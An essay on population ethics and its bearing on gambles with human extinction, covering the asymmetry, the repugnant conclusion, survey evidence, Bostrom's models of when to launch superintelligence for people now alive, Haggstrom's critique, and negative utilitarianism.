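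Someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make more promises just to keep them. Likewise, parents have a reason to ensure that if they create a child, the child's life is worth living. They comply by having a happy child or no child, and fail only if they have a miserable one. This yields both halves of the asymmetry. Frick argues that his theory can also deal with the non-identity problem, which arises when a choice changes who will be born.

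Critics doubt that the theory explains as much as it is meant to. Aaron (2022) argues that the proposed analogies with procreation fail, and denies that acting for people's sake implies having no reason to create them. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons concerned with states of the world and reasons concerned with the people in them. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider his account more plausible than earlier ones but question how he derives the asymmetry from the conditional principle.

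If Frick is right, the happiness of people who would exist only if the gamble succeeded gives nobody a reason to take it, but everyone has a reason not to risk the lives of people who already exist. Pummer gives future happiness a little more weight in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, where he argues that it can't require us to create people but can help make creating them permissible. This explains why a couple may have a child whose life will contain some suffering. It is harder to apply to the gamble, because the child who suffers also enjoys the happiness, while the people extinction would kill are not the people success would create.

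Uncertainty about a child's welfare raises another problem for the asymmetry. Suppose that a couple's child would have a 99% chance of a welfare of 8 and a 1% chance of −8. If happiness counts for nothing and misery counts in full, having the child has an expected value of −0.08. Any child might turn out to be miserable, so having children would always be wrong unless there were some other reason to do it. A vast population would be far worse. If one in a million of a hundred trillion future people had a miserable life, there would be 100 million such lives, and the happiness of everyone else would not offset them. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) notes that some philosophers have claimed that the asymmetry should lead us to favour human extinction for this reason, although others dispute it.

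In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) looks for a theory that keeps the asymmetry and treats uncertainty plausibly. Thomas proposes principles that reduce choices under uncertainty to choices without it, and choices about many people to choices about one. Much then depends on what we believe about having a single child. If a large chance of happiness can make up for a small chance of misery, without giving anyone a duty to have the child, then the happy majority of a vast population could presumably make up for its miserable minority. Creating that population would be acceptable, but the extra happiness still wouldn't be a reason to put everyone alive in danger.

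### The repugnant conclusion

The total view avoids all these difficulties by counting every life worth living as an improvement. Its main drawback is that it implies what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) uses Parfit's formulation: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger population that would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living.

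Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion. Twenty trillion people with a welfare of 0.1 each have a total of two trillion, so on the total view their world is better.

People who reject the total view may still have to accept this conclusion, because Parfit's mere addition argument leads to it from premises that many of them hold:

- World A contains ten billion people at 100.
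- World A+ contains the same people, still at 100, and ten billion others at 40. The two groups don't affect each other.
- World B contains the twenty billion people of A+, all of them at 75.

A+ doesn't seem worse than A, since it only adds people with good lives. B seems better than A+, because it is more equal and has higher total welfare, at 1.5 trillion instead of 1.4 trillion. If A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A. We can repeat these steps from B. Adding twenty billion people with welfare of 35 and then levelling everyone out at 56 produces a world of forty billion people that is better than B. After enough rounds, the population is enormous and everyone's life is barely worth living.

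Broome's example of the man and the woman is a small version of this argument. Someone who believes in a neutral range can limit how far it goes. If A+ is incomparable with A, then B is not worse than A, and for the same reason the world of forty billion is not worse than B. But that world may still be worse than A, because "not worse than" doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next when outcomes are incomparable. This is an advantage of the neutral range, to weigh against its greediness.

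In the opening case, people in the larger future are just as happy as people in the smaller one, so accepting what the total view implies there doesn't mean accepting the repugnant conclusion. But the total view also supports much less attractive gambles. Suppose success would produce a million times as many people, each with a life only a thousandth as good. Total welfare would still be 1,000 times greater, so the total view would favour the gamble at any extinction risk below 99.9%, even though success would replace a flourishing civilisation with a huge and dreary one.

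### Average and critical-level views

On the average view, the mere addition argument fails at the first step, because adding people at 40 lowers the average from 100 to 70. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, considers whether average and critical-level theories can accommodate the intuition that creating people is neutral. Each theory makes additions neutral at only one level of wellbeing, which is the average on the average view and the critical level on a critical-level view.

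Most moral philosophers reject the average view because of cases like one that Caviola and colleagues describe. Ten people live in extreme misery, each with a welfare of −90. Adding an eleventh at −80 raises the average to about −89, so the average view implies that creating another miserable person improves the world. The view also implies that the value of a new life depends on unrelated people. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, whether it is good to have a child today depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

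For the same reason, the average view doesn't always count against the trade. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average welfare of 2, and that the smaller future would contain a trillion people at 8. The average over all of history would be about 7.5. A future a million times larger would raise it to almost 8, while extinction now would leave it at about 2. Someone who wanted the highest expected average would accept up to about a 9% risk of extinction. If past lives had been as good as future ones, the extra people would leave the average unchanged and there would be no reason to gamble.

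A critical-level view avoids the original repugnant conclusion by counting lives barely worth living as a loss. If the critical level is 5, a life at 0.1 lowers the value of the world by 4.9, and adding more such lives lowers it further. But adding people at 4, whose lives are worth living, also makes the world worse. Adding twenty of them lowers its value by 20, whereas adding one person in agony at −10 lowers it by 15. The view therefore implies that creating the person in agony would be better, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion.

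Lowering the critical level makes such cases less common but brings the theory closer to the repugnant conclusion. Even with a critical level of 5, enough people at 5.1 would be better than ten billion people at 100, although the lives at 5.1 would at least be clearly worth living. The trade depends on whether future people's welfare is above the critical level. If the critical level is 5, each person at 8 adds 3, so a future with a million times as many people is still a million times as valuable. If it is 9, each person at 8 subtracts 1, so the larger future is a million times worse.

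Variable value theories also reduce the gain from a larger future, because the total value that extra people add levels off as the population grows. If the smaller future already had 90% of the most value that any number of people at that level of welfare could add, the larger future could be worth at most about 11% more. The highest risk worth accepting would then be 10%, instead of the 99.9999% that follows from the total view.

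Every theory has drawbacks, so the question is how much the repugnant conclusion should count against the total view. Zuber and colleagues, 29 authors including Broome, Greaves and Ord, agree that an adequate theory of population doesn't have to avoid it. Some of them think the conclusion is true, while others treat it as one consideration among many or doubt that it makes sense. Their agreement is evidence about expert opinion and doesn't prove the total view, but it means that an opponent of the trade needs more than the repugnant conclusion to reject the first premise.

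### What people think when researchers ask them

Broome calls neutrality our most common intuition. Caviola and colleagues tested whether ordinary people share it, as part of nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. In one experiment, 157 Americans imagined a world of people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, then rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person in it. The scale ran from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one. The two ratings are about equally far from 4, so participants showed neither neutrality nor the asymmetry.

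A second experiment, with 369 Americans, varied how many people the world already contained. Adding a happy person scored 5.64 in an empty world and 4.74 in a world of ten billion people. Adding an unhappy person scored 2.38 and 3.14, respectively. Fewer than 2% of participants chose the options to answer that the question made no sense or that they didn't know.

These answers seem to support the first premise, but other experiments in the series make that conclusion harder to draw. The researchers asked 789 people to choose between two civilisations that differed only in size, one ten times larger than the other. When everyone was happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, with an average rating of 5.12 out of 7. The rating fell to 4.33 for ten million people against one million, and to 3.71 for ten billion against one billion, a slight preference for the smaller civilisation.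 Participants' median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was little more than a million. The instructions ruled out overcrowding and shortages, but several participants still mentioned crowding in their comments.

Happiness per person also mattered a great deal. In an experiment with 461 people, participants compared 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100 with larger populations at lower levels. They tended to prefer 100,000 people at 90, but preferred the smaller population when the 100,000 were at 50. They even preferred it to a billion people at 50, although the billion had 500,000 times as much total happiness. Asking people to reflect carefully instead of following their first reaction raised the average rating for the billion from 2.91 to 3.55, closer to the total view but still below the midpoint of 4.

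Many participants may not have grasped the totals. In another experiment, only 47% of 825 participants recognised that 4,000 people at 60 have the same total happiness as 6,000 people at 40. The preference for a higher average remained among participants who got the totals right, so confusion doesn't fully explain it.

Participants also weighed happiness and suffering less evenly when they judged whole populations. On average, 474 people said that if everyone in a population were either extremely happy or extremely unhappy, about 75% would have to be happy for the population's existence to be a good thing. The researchers compared the happiness to falling in love and the unhappiness to torture, which may not be equally intense. When they told 278 other people that the happiness and unhappiness were mild and equally intense, the average fell to about 61%, and the most common answer was 51%.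 Some people therefore seem to give suffering extra weight, but many don't.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber used a thought experiment of Parfit's, asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked these from best to worst in that order then said which difference was greater. Someone who cares mainly about the deaths will choose the difference between no catastrophe and 80%, while someone who cares mainly about the lost future will choose the difference between 80% and 100%, and so find extinction uniquely bad.

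Different groups saw different versions. In the sterilisation version, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. Another version included a reminder to think about long-term consequences. In a utopian version, humanity would have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way" if it survived. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

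| Participants | Basic version | Sterilisation | Long-term reminder | Utopia |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| British public (1,251) | 23% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| US public (855) | 19% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students (196) | 37% | – | – | 77% |
| People who put existential risk first (71) | 86% | – | – | 95% |

The utopian version made a large difference, so most people think a good future matters when someone draws their attention to it. But they may not value it for the number of happy lives, because participants in that version also read that extinction would mean losing all human knowledge and culture. In a separate study by Schubert and colleagues, 183 Americans rated whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and their average rating was only 4.45 out of 7.

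More recent surveys suggest that people have other reasons for wanting humanity to continue. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within a century would be bad, while between 7% and 9% thought it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die.

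### How much weight intuitions can bear

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that nearly everyone finds adding happy people neutral. They are weaker evidence about what people think they ought to do, because most of the questions were about which world is better. Someone can rate a world with an extra happy person as better and still think that nobody has a duty to create her. Caviola and colleagues cite a study by the economist Dean Spears that came closer to the question of duty by asking about a couple considering another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought that both a life full of happiness and a life full of suffering would be morally relevant to the decision, while only 15% thought that suffering alone was relevant. But participants could consider the child's happiness relevant without thinking that the couple had a duty to have the child.

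No survey can show that the first premise is true. Participants' answers don't fit together well, since on average they thought that adding one happy person to ten billion others made things better but preferred a happy civilisation of one billion to one of ten billion. Philosophers' intuitions conflict too, as the mere addition argument shows, so some of those intuitions must be mistaken. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene ask whether a clash between utilitarianism and intuition is a problem for the theory or for the intuition. The answer probably depends on the case. Intuitions about billions of people deserve less trust than most, because people find such numbers hard to imagine, whereas the judgment that Nine is better than Five involves one person and little arithmetic.

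None of these studies asked whether people would risk extinction to create a larger population. A mild preference for adding a happy person is a long way from accepting a chance that everyone dies, and it doesn't imply that a million additions are worth a million times as much as one. The proportional increase comes from the total view, and the other theories give different answers about the opening case:

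| View | Is a vastly larger, equally happy population better? |
|---|---|
| Total | Yes, in proportion to its size |
| Average | Only if it raises the average over all of history |
| Variable value | Yes, but the gain levels off as numbers grow |
| Critical level | Yes if the lives are above the critical level, no if they are below it |
| Neutral range | Yes if the lives are above the range; neither better nor worse if they are within it |
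| Person-affecting | Only if people who will exist anyway benefit |
| Person-affecting, with the strict asymmetry | No, unless benefits to people who will exist anyway outweigh the added miserable lives |

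## The same choice when only people now alive count

The total view usually favours waiting until a dangerous technology is safer, because a delay of a few decades is a tiny part of a future that could last a billion years. But about 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's count, and most people now alive will die within decades. If the technology could save them, many of them would die during the wait. A person-affecting view, which gives no weight to creating extra people, can therefore favour running a larger risk of extinction than the total view does, and running it sooner.

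Bostrom noticed this conflict in 2003, when he estimated how many potential lives are lost for each second that space settlement is delayed. He first assumed that nobody alive at the time would survive to benefit from settlement. On a person-affecting view, extinction would then be bad mainly because it would shorten six billion lives by perhaps 40 years each. That would be a huge disaster, but he thought it comparable in scale to world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be one important aim among several.

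Bostrom then questioned the assumption. A breakthrough against ageing might come within people's lifetimes, and he thought technological forecasts had too poor a record for anyone to put the chance below about 1%. People who lived long enough might go on to enjoy billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. Extra money adds little to the well-being of someone already rich, but he saw no clear reason why extra life and greater mental powers must lose their value in the same way. If they don't, even a 1% chance of them is worth an enormous amount to people now alive. They would lose that chance if humanity went extinct, or if they died of old age first. He concluded that when speed and safety conflict, a total utilitarian should always choose safety, while a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying before the breakthrough comes.

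### The break-even risk

The 2026 working paper quantifies this conflict for superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

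If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, and the only alternative is never to launch it, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. This is the earlier rule, p < 1 − 1/k, with k equal to 35. But k now measures what the same people gain. A gamble that created a million times as many people and did nothing for anyone alive would have a k of 1, and no risk at all would be worth taking for it.

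The more general condition includes the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

Here m0 and m1 are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if those 60 years were twice as good, and to 93% if they were ten times as good.

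Bostrom gives these limits under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk", but he has since explained that he doesn't mean a 97% risk is acceptable. The figure is the risk above which launching no longer raises life expectancy, under assumptions that leave out a great deal. He sets aside the impersonal analysis, which would count future generations, and states that his models don't by themselves support any policy. Two texts of the paper are in circulation, both labelled version 1.0. In one he writes that it "becomes clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise individual life expectancy, and in the other that this "becomes plausible".

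### How long to wait

People could also delay the launch to do more work on safety. In Bostrom's basic timing model, each person faces a 2.5% risk of death each year before the launch, and the risk that the launch kills everyone falls by a fixed fraction each year.

Suppose the launch risk is 20% and falls by a tenth every year. Waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life, so these deaths reduce the average person's chance of such a life by about two percentage points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by five points, while deaths during that year reduce the average chance by little more than one, so the best delay is 9.4 years.

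In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r),

where r is the rate of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate. For progress of 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch risk is about 19%. People who followed this rule would therefore stop waiting long before superintelligence was safe. With progress of 50% a year they would hold out for a risk of about 3%, but they would reach it within five years even from a starting risk of 95%. With progress of 1% a year they would launch immediately at any risk below 69%, since waiting would achieve so little. The longest delays come from a very high initial risk combined with slow progress. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best delay is 58 years.

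### Discounting, better lives and the value of extra years

Most of those 1,400 years are far off, and many people care less about the distant future than about the next few decades. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a remaining life of 40 years is worth about 18 present years, and one of 1,400 years is worth about 33. Success then makes a remaining life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable.

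Bostrom then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which makes hurrying more attractive again. Finally, he allows for the diminishing value of extra years. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubles or ends at once, which suggests that they value a second 40 years less than the first. Following estimates from health economics, he makes the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, so doubling that length makes the life about 1.67 times as valuable.

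The table adds these assumptions one at a time. The delays are Bostrom's. His formulas give the break-even risks in the second column, which are for a choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk | Best delay: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Best delay: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Best delay: 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
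| Adding a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Adding lives twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | none |
| Adding diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

An ordinary discount rate more than halves the 97% figure. The delays change less when safety improves quickly. When it improves slowly, as in the last column, the best policy can change from launching immediately to waiting a generation.

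Increasing how good life would be afterwards has a limited effect on the choice. With a 3% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, people should wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, even if life afterwards would be 10,000 times as good. When the possible gain is that large, the choice depends almost entirely on the chance of getting it, and waiting improves that chance. The size of the large future cancelled out of the total view's calculation for much the same reason.

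The value of extra years matters more. Without discounting, Bostrom's power of 0.74 makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40, which lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 93%. If 1,400 years were merely twice as valuable as 40, the break-even risk would be 50%, and if they were 10% more valuable, it would be 9%. The estimates he relies on come from research on health and length of life, and nobody has experience of choosing between 40 years and 1,400.

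### A pause just before deployment

Safety research might go faster once people can study the system they intend to launch. Bostrom therefore separates the time needed to build a system that can do general work at or above human level from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. In one scenario, the system already exists and its risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year after that. With the assumptions in the last row of the table, the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%. Both pauses end exactly when progress slows. If the risk starts at 80% or more, the best pause is 6.3 years.

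In another scenario, building the system would normally take ten years, during which the risk falls by only 5% a year. If people could speed up the building, and the risk of an immediate launch were 20% or 50%, they should launch 8.7 years earlier than they otherwise would. Under this strategy, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", they would build the system as fast as possible and then spend 1.3 years making it safer.

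This advice rests on rates of progress that he assumes and nobody has measured. It also requires developers to pause just when the finished system is most valuable to them. If they hurried through the first stage and competition then prevented the pause, they would still gain an earlier launch, but at the full initial risk and without the rapid safety progress the pause was meant to provide.

### The models of Binder and Jones

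Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, also weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the danger of waiting. But the danger of waiting in his model is a background risk to civilisation, and Bostrom lists the paper among work that mostly takes the impersonal perspective. According to Bostrom, the best time to launch in Binder's model is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. If "safety" means the chance of surviving the launch, this is almost Bostrom's own rule, with the background risk in place of ordinary mortality.

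That makes it possible to see where the disagreement between the two views comes from. Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, for as long as people keep working on it. The same rule gives very different answers depending on what a year of waiting costs:

| What is lost by waiting | Loss per year | Launch when the risk reaches | Best delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lives of people now alive | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
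| Humanity's future, at a 10% risk of extinction per century | 0.1% | 1% | 28.5 years |
| One year of a billion-year future, with no other danger | one part in a billion | about 1 in 100 million | 160 years |

People who hold the total view and people who care only about those now alive could agree on every fact about superintelligence and still choose dates for it more than a century apart. They would disagree much less if civilisation were already in great danger, since a background risk of 2.5% a year would give people who hold the total view about as much reason to hurry as there is in Bostrom's model.

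In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how long to keep using a technology that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction each year. A utilitarian planner makes the choice, aiming to maximize total welfare without putting any individual's prospects first. Bostrom reports that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value (the curvature of utility).

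An example with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life is worth 5 at today's level of consumption, and consuming 1% more would add about 0.01. If value rises with the logarithm of consumption, every doubling adds the same amount, and a hundredfold increase adds 4.6. A year of life is then worth 9.6, and the increase would justify a risk of death of up to 48%. With greater curvature, so that the value of an extra unit of consumption falls with the square of consumption, a hundredfold increase adds only 0.99, and no increase can add more than 1. The justifiable risk then can't exceed about 17%, however rich people become.

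Longer life changes this, since extra years don't lose value just because people are already rich. If the technology also doubled the length of life in the second case, the limit would rise from about 17% to 58%. Bostrom notes that Jones similarly finds that reducing mortality greatly increases the total risk worth tolerating. The case for accepting a large risk on behalf of people now alive therefore depends much more on the hope of living longer than on becoming rich.

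### Who gains and who loses

People differ widely from the average of 40 remaining years. With safety progress of 10% a year, the basic formula applied to individuals implies that someone with ten years left would launch at any risk below about 48%, while someone with 60 years left would wait until the risk fell to 13%. If the risk started at 50%, the first person would wait about four months and the second almost 13 years.

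Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. People who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. He adds that many theories of justice give extra weight to the worst off, which would favour an earlier launch. On average, people in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich countries, even though they are younger.

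One objection is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. This view would favour launching superintelligence much later, since the young could lose most of a normal life and the old would gain little. Bostrom suspects that the view is attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful superintelligence might remove. Even now, many old people want more time. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a year of life they would trade for excellent health, over two-thirds offered a month or less.

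All these calculations assume that everyone who survives the launch receives the longer life. If only 1% of survivors received it and the others still had 40 years, the average among survivors would be 53.6 years. The launch would therefore raise the average at any extinction risk below 25%, even though 99% of people would face that risk without gaining any years.

Another difficulty is that Bostrom, in a footnote, allows the risk to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that the launch kills. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain and giving the remaining 3% very long lives. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations has a reason to think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who could have descendants.

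Bostrom has replied that the simple model omits distribution and the diminishing value of extra years, which is why he added more complicated ones. He also thinks that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting a technology advance, even if the consequences are the same, and that an equal chance for everyone may be better than a very unequal result. These are good reasons to treat the two bargains differently, but his formulas don't include them, so a favourable result can't settle whether a launch would be permissible.

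### What people want besides longer lives

People now alive also care about others. A grandmother might prefer a later launch than would be best for her, because her grandchildren have more to lose. Bostrom replies that the young also love their parents and grandparents, so these wishes may roughly cancel out.

This doesn't account for people's wish that humanity should continue, which has no obvious counterpart on the other side. A parent may want her children to have children, and people who won't live to see the next century may still hope that humanity does. The surveys by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues suggest that such concerns are common. Someone who thinks only the interests of existing people matter could still give these wishes weight, because existing people have them.

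A mild wish for humanity to survive leaves Bostrom's conclusion almost unchanged, but a very strong one supports a much longer delay, as the total view does. In the basic model, suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. If each person values humanity's survival as much as 40 extra years of their own life, the best delay rises from eight months to about eleven. If they value it as much as 1,400 extra years, the best delay is about seven years, and if they value it ten times as much as that, it is about 28 years.

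The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences, which is a deeper mistake than leaving out one wish. He imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects them to find the question absurd rather than name 20%, or even 1%. An advocate of early launch could reply that people misunderstand their own interests. Haggstrom considers this paternalism, and an especially bad kind when the supposed benefit comes with a large chance of killing everyone.

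He offers no survey to support his guess. People accept dangerous operations when they understand that they would otherwise die, so their first reaction to an unfamiliar bargain may not last. But the patient in Bostrom's comparison decides for herself, and her death wouldn't end humanity. The paper doesn't discuss consent, which Haggstrom considers essential.

### Whether so narrow a standpoint should guide policy

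Haggstrom fears that policymakers and the heads of AI companies will use the paper to argue for haste. He accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticized. The bold claim here would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a person-affecting view. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a later time that may never come.

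Bostrom has answered similar complaints from other critics. He says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it may form part of a more plausible view. He also says it is normal in philosophy to examine one part of a complicated subject at a time. He has written several papers from the impersonal perspective, which he thinks is even further from how governments decide. Governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

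Governments give priority to the living, but they aren't indifferent to humanity ending, even if the living do well. Rules for storing nuclear waste, for example, protect people who won't be born for centuries. The paper's title limits it to existing people, but some of its conclusions are worded more broadly. Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without adding that it is appropriate only from one standpoint. Haggstrom's charge of bad faith goes further than the evidence, but his worry about how people will read the paper is reasonable.

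Bostrom gives several reasons not to base policy directly on his models. Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and an attempt to force a delay might push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He finds it less dangerous for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead, and any lead is a few months.

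Two of the paper's assumptions affect its conclusions even for someone who cares only about people now alive. The first is that a failed launch means death at worst. If failure could instead leave people alive in misery, the break-even risks would be lower. The second is that no treatment for ageing arrives before superintelligence. Bostrom considers what would happen if medicine alone reduced the yearly risk of death to 1 in 1,400, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. If the system already existed and the initial risk were 50%, the best pause for people now alive would then grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%.

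## Where the goals of positive and negative utilitarians part

In the opening case, everyone in the larger future is happy, but a real future of that size would probably include some terrible lives. Utilitarians agree that only welfare matters, but they disagree about how much happiness in other people's lives would make up for the terrible ones. Some think no amount would be enough, so for them the main danger of the gamble is the terrible lives that would probably exist if it succeeded.

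### From happiness alone to suffering alone

Let H stand for the total happiness in an outcome and S for the total suffering. The main views then form a range:

| View | Value of an outcome |
|---|---|
| Strict positive utilitarianism | H |
| Classical utilitarianism | H − S |
| Weighted negative utilitarianism | H − w × S, where w is greater than 1 |
| Lexical-threshold negative utilitarianism | Both count, but no amount of H can make up for some amounts of S |
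| Strict negative utilitarianism | −S |

A strict positive utilitarian would care about suffering only where it interfered with happiness. A weighted view belongs to both families, since it gives priority to reducing suffering but still treats creating happiness as a goal.

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord sorts the negative views in much the same way, although he calls the weighted kind "weak" and the strict kind "absolute". He also describes a lexical view without a threshold, on which happiness can't outweigh even the slightest suffering and only breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering.

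### One miserable life in a thousand

Suppose that 99.9% of the people in a vast future have a welfare of +50 and the other 0.1% have a welfare of −500. Each miserable life is ten times as bad for the person living it as a happy life is good for someone else. In every 1,000 lives, happiness adds up to 999 × 50 = 49,950 and suffering to 500, so happiness outweighs suffering by about 100 to 1. The value of 1,000 lives is therefore

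49,950 − 500w.

| View | Value of 1,000 lives |
|---|---:|
| Strict positive | 49,950 |
| Classical (w = 1) | 49,450 |
| Weighted, w = 10 | 44,950 |
| Weighted, w = 100 | −50 |
| Weighted, w = 200 | −50,050 |
| Strict negative | −500 |

The future is better than an empty world if w is below 99.9 and worse if w is above it. Making the population larger doesn't change this, because happiness and suffering grow in proportion. On a lexical-threshold view, if a life at −500 is beyond the threshold, the future is worse than an empty world however many happy people it contains.

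If the smaller future in the gamble has the same mix of lives as the larger one, the exact value of w makes no difference as long as it is below 99.9. Extra weight on suffering lowers the value of both futures by the same proportion, so accepting the gamble is still better at any extinction risk below 99.9999%.

Once w is above 99.9, both futures have negative value and the rule reverses, so accepting is better only if the risk of extinction is *higher* than 99.9999%. At the 1% risk in the opening case, accepting is 990,000 times as bad as refusing, because it carries a 99% chance of a million times as much misery. Extinction, with a value of zero, is now the best available outcome, unless dying out itself causes more suffering than it prevents.

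A strict negative utilitarian would reject a future with even a tiny proportion of suffering. If one person in a billion were miserable, the weight w would have to be about 100 million before the future counted as bad overall on a weighted view. But a population of a hundred trillion would still include 100,000 miserable people, and a strict negative utilitarian compares that number with zero in an empty world.

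Strict negative utilitarianism can also favour a large population over a small one. If humanity refused the gamble and one in a thousand of its ten billion people were miserable, there would be ten million miserable lives, 100 times as many as in the larger future. A strict negative utilitarian would then prefer either result of the gamble to refusing it.

### Why happiness might not make up for torment

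The philosopher Karl Popper suggested in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that suffering calls for our help in a way that a chance to make a contented person happier does not. In his view, pleasure can never make up for pain, least of all when the two belong to different people. Ord notes that Popper meant this as a principle for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, and later explained that he had not intended it as a test of right action.

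Popper's remark conflates two contrasts, one between suffering and happiness and the other between people who are badly off and people who are well off. To separate them, Ord suggests imagining a choice between sparing a very fortunate person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who would rather help the wretched person gives priority to the worst off, and many philosophers who believe happiness can outweigh suffering also accept that priority.

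Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" appeals to a stronger intuition. Omelas is a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a locked room. Most citizens accept this, but a few leave for good. The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld uses a similar, older case from William James to argue that others' happiness can't make up for one person's torment.

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) doubts that cases like Omelas are about the value of outcomes. The citizens who leave do nothing for the child, so he thinks they are refusing to take part in a wrong. Mayerfeld reports that his intuition survives even when nobody uses the victim as a means to happiness, but Mogensen doesn't share that intuition. If the child lived in a distant country and people could rescue her only by destroying Omelas, he wouldn't find it obvious that they should. Most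 of the miserable people in a vast future would resemble this distant child, since their suffering would exist alongside other people's happiness without producing it.

Classical utilitarianism implies something worse than the repugnant conclusion. Suppose one world has ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each, or one trillion in total. A second world has ten billion people in torment at −500 and 70 trillion people with lives barely worth living, at 0.1. The torment adds up to −5 trillion and the other lives to 7 trillion, so the second world's total is two trillion and classical utilitarianism ranks it higher. Philosophers call this the very repugnant conclusion. Giving suffering ten times the weight only raises the number of barely worthwhile lives needed to a little over 510 trillion. To avoid the conclusion, a utilitarian has to hold that some suffering cannot be compensated for,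 or deny that lives barely worth living can add up in this way.

Mogensen shows that a lexical threshold follows from two claims that many people find plausible:

1. Some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many wonderful lives we add to the world, we make it worse if we also add enough lives that are only just not worth living.

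He also assumes that any two populations can be ranked, that the rankings are consistent with one another, and that they don't depend on people unaffected by the choice.

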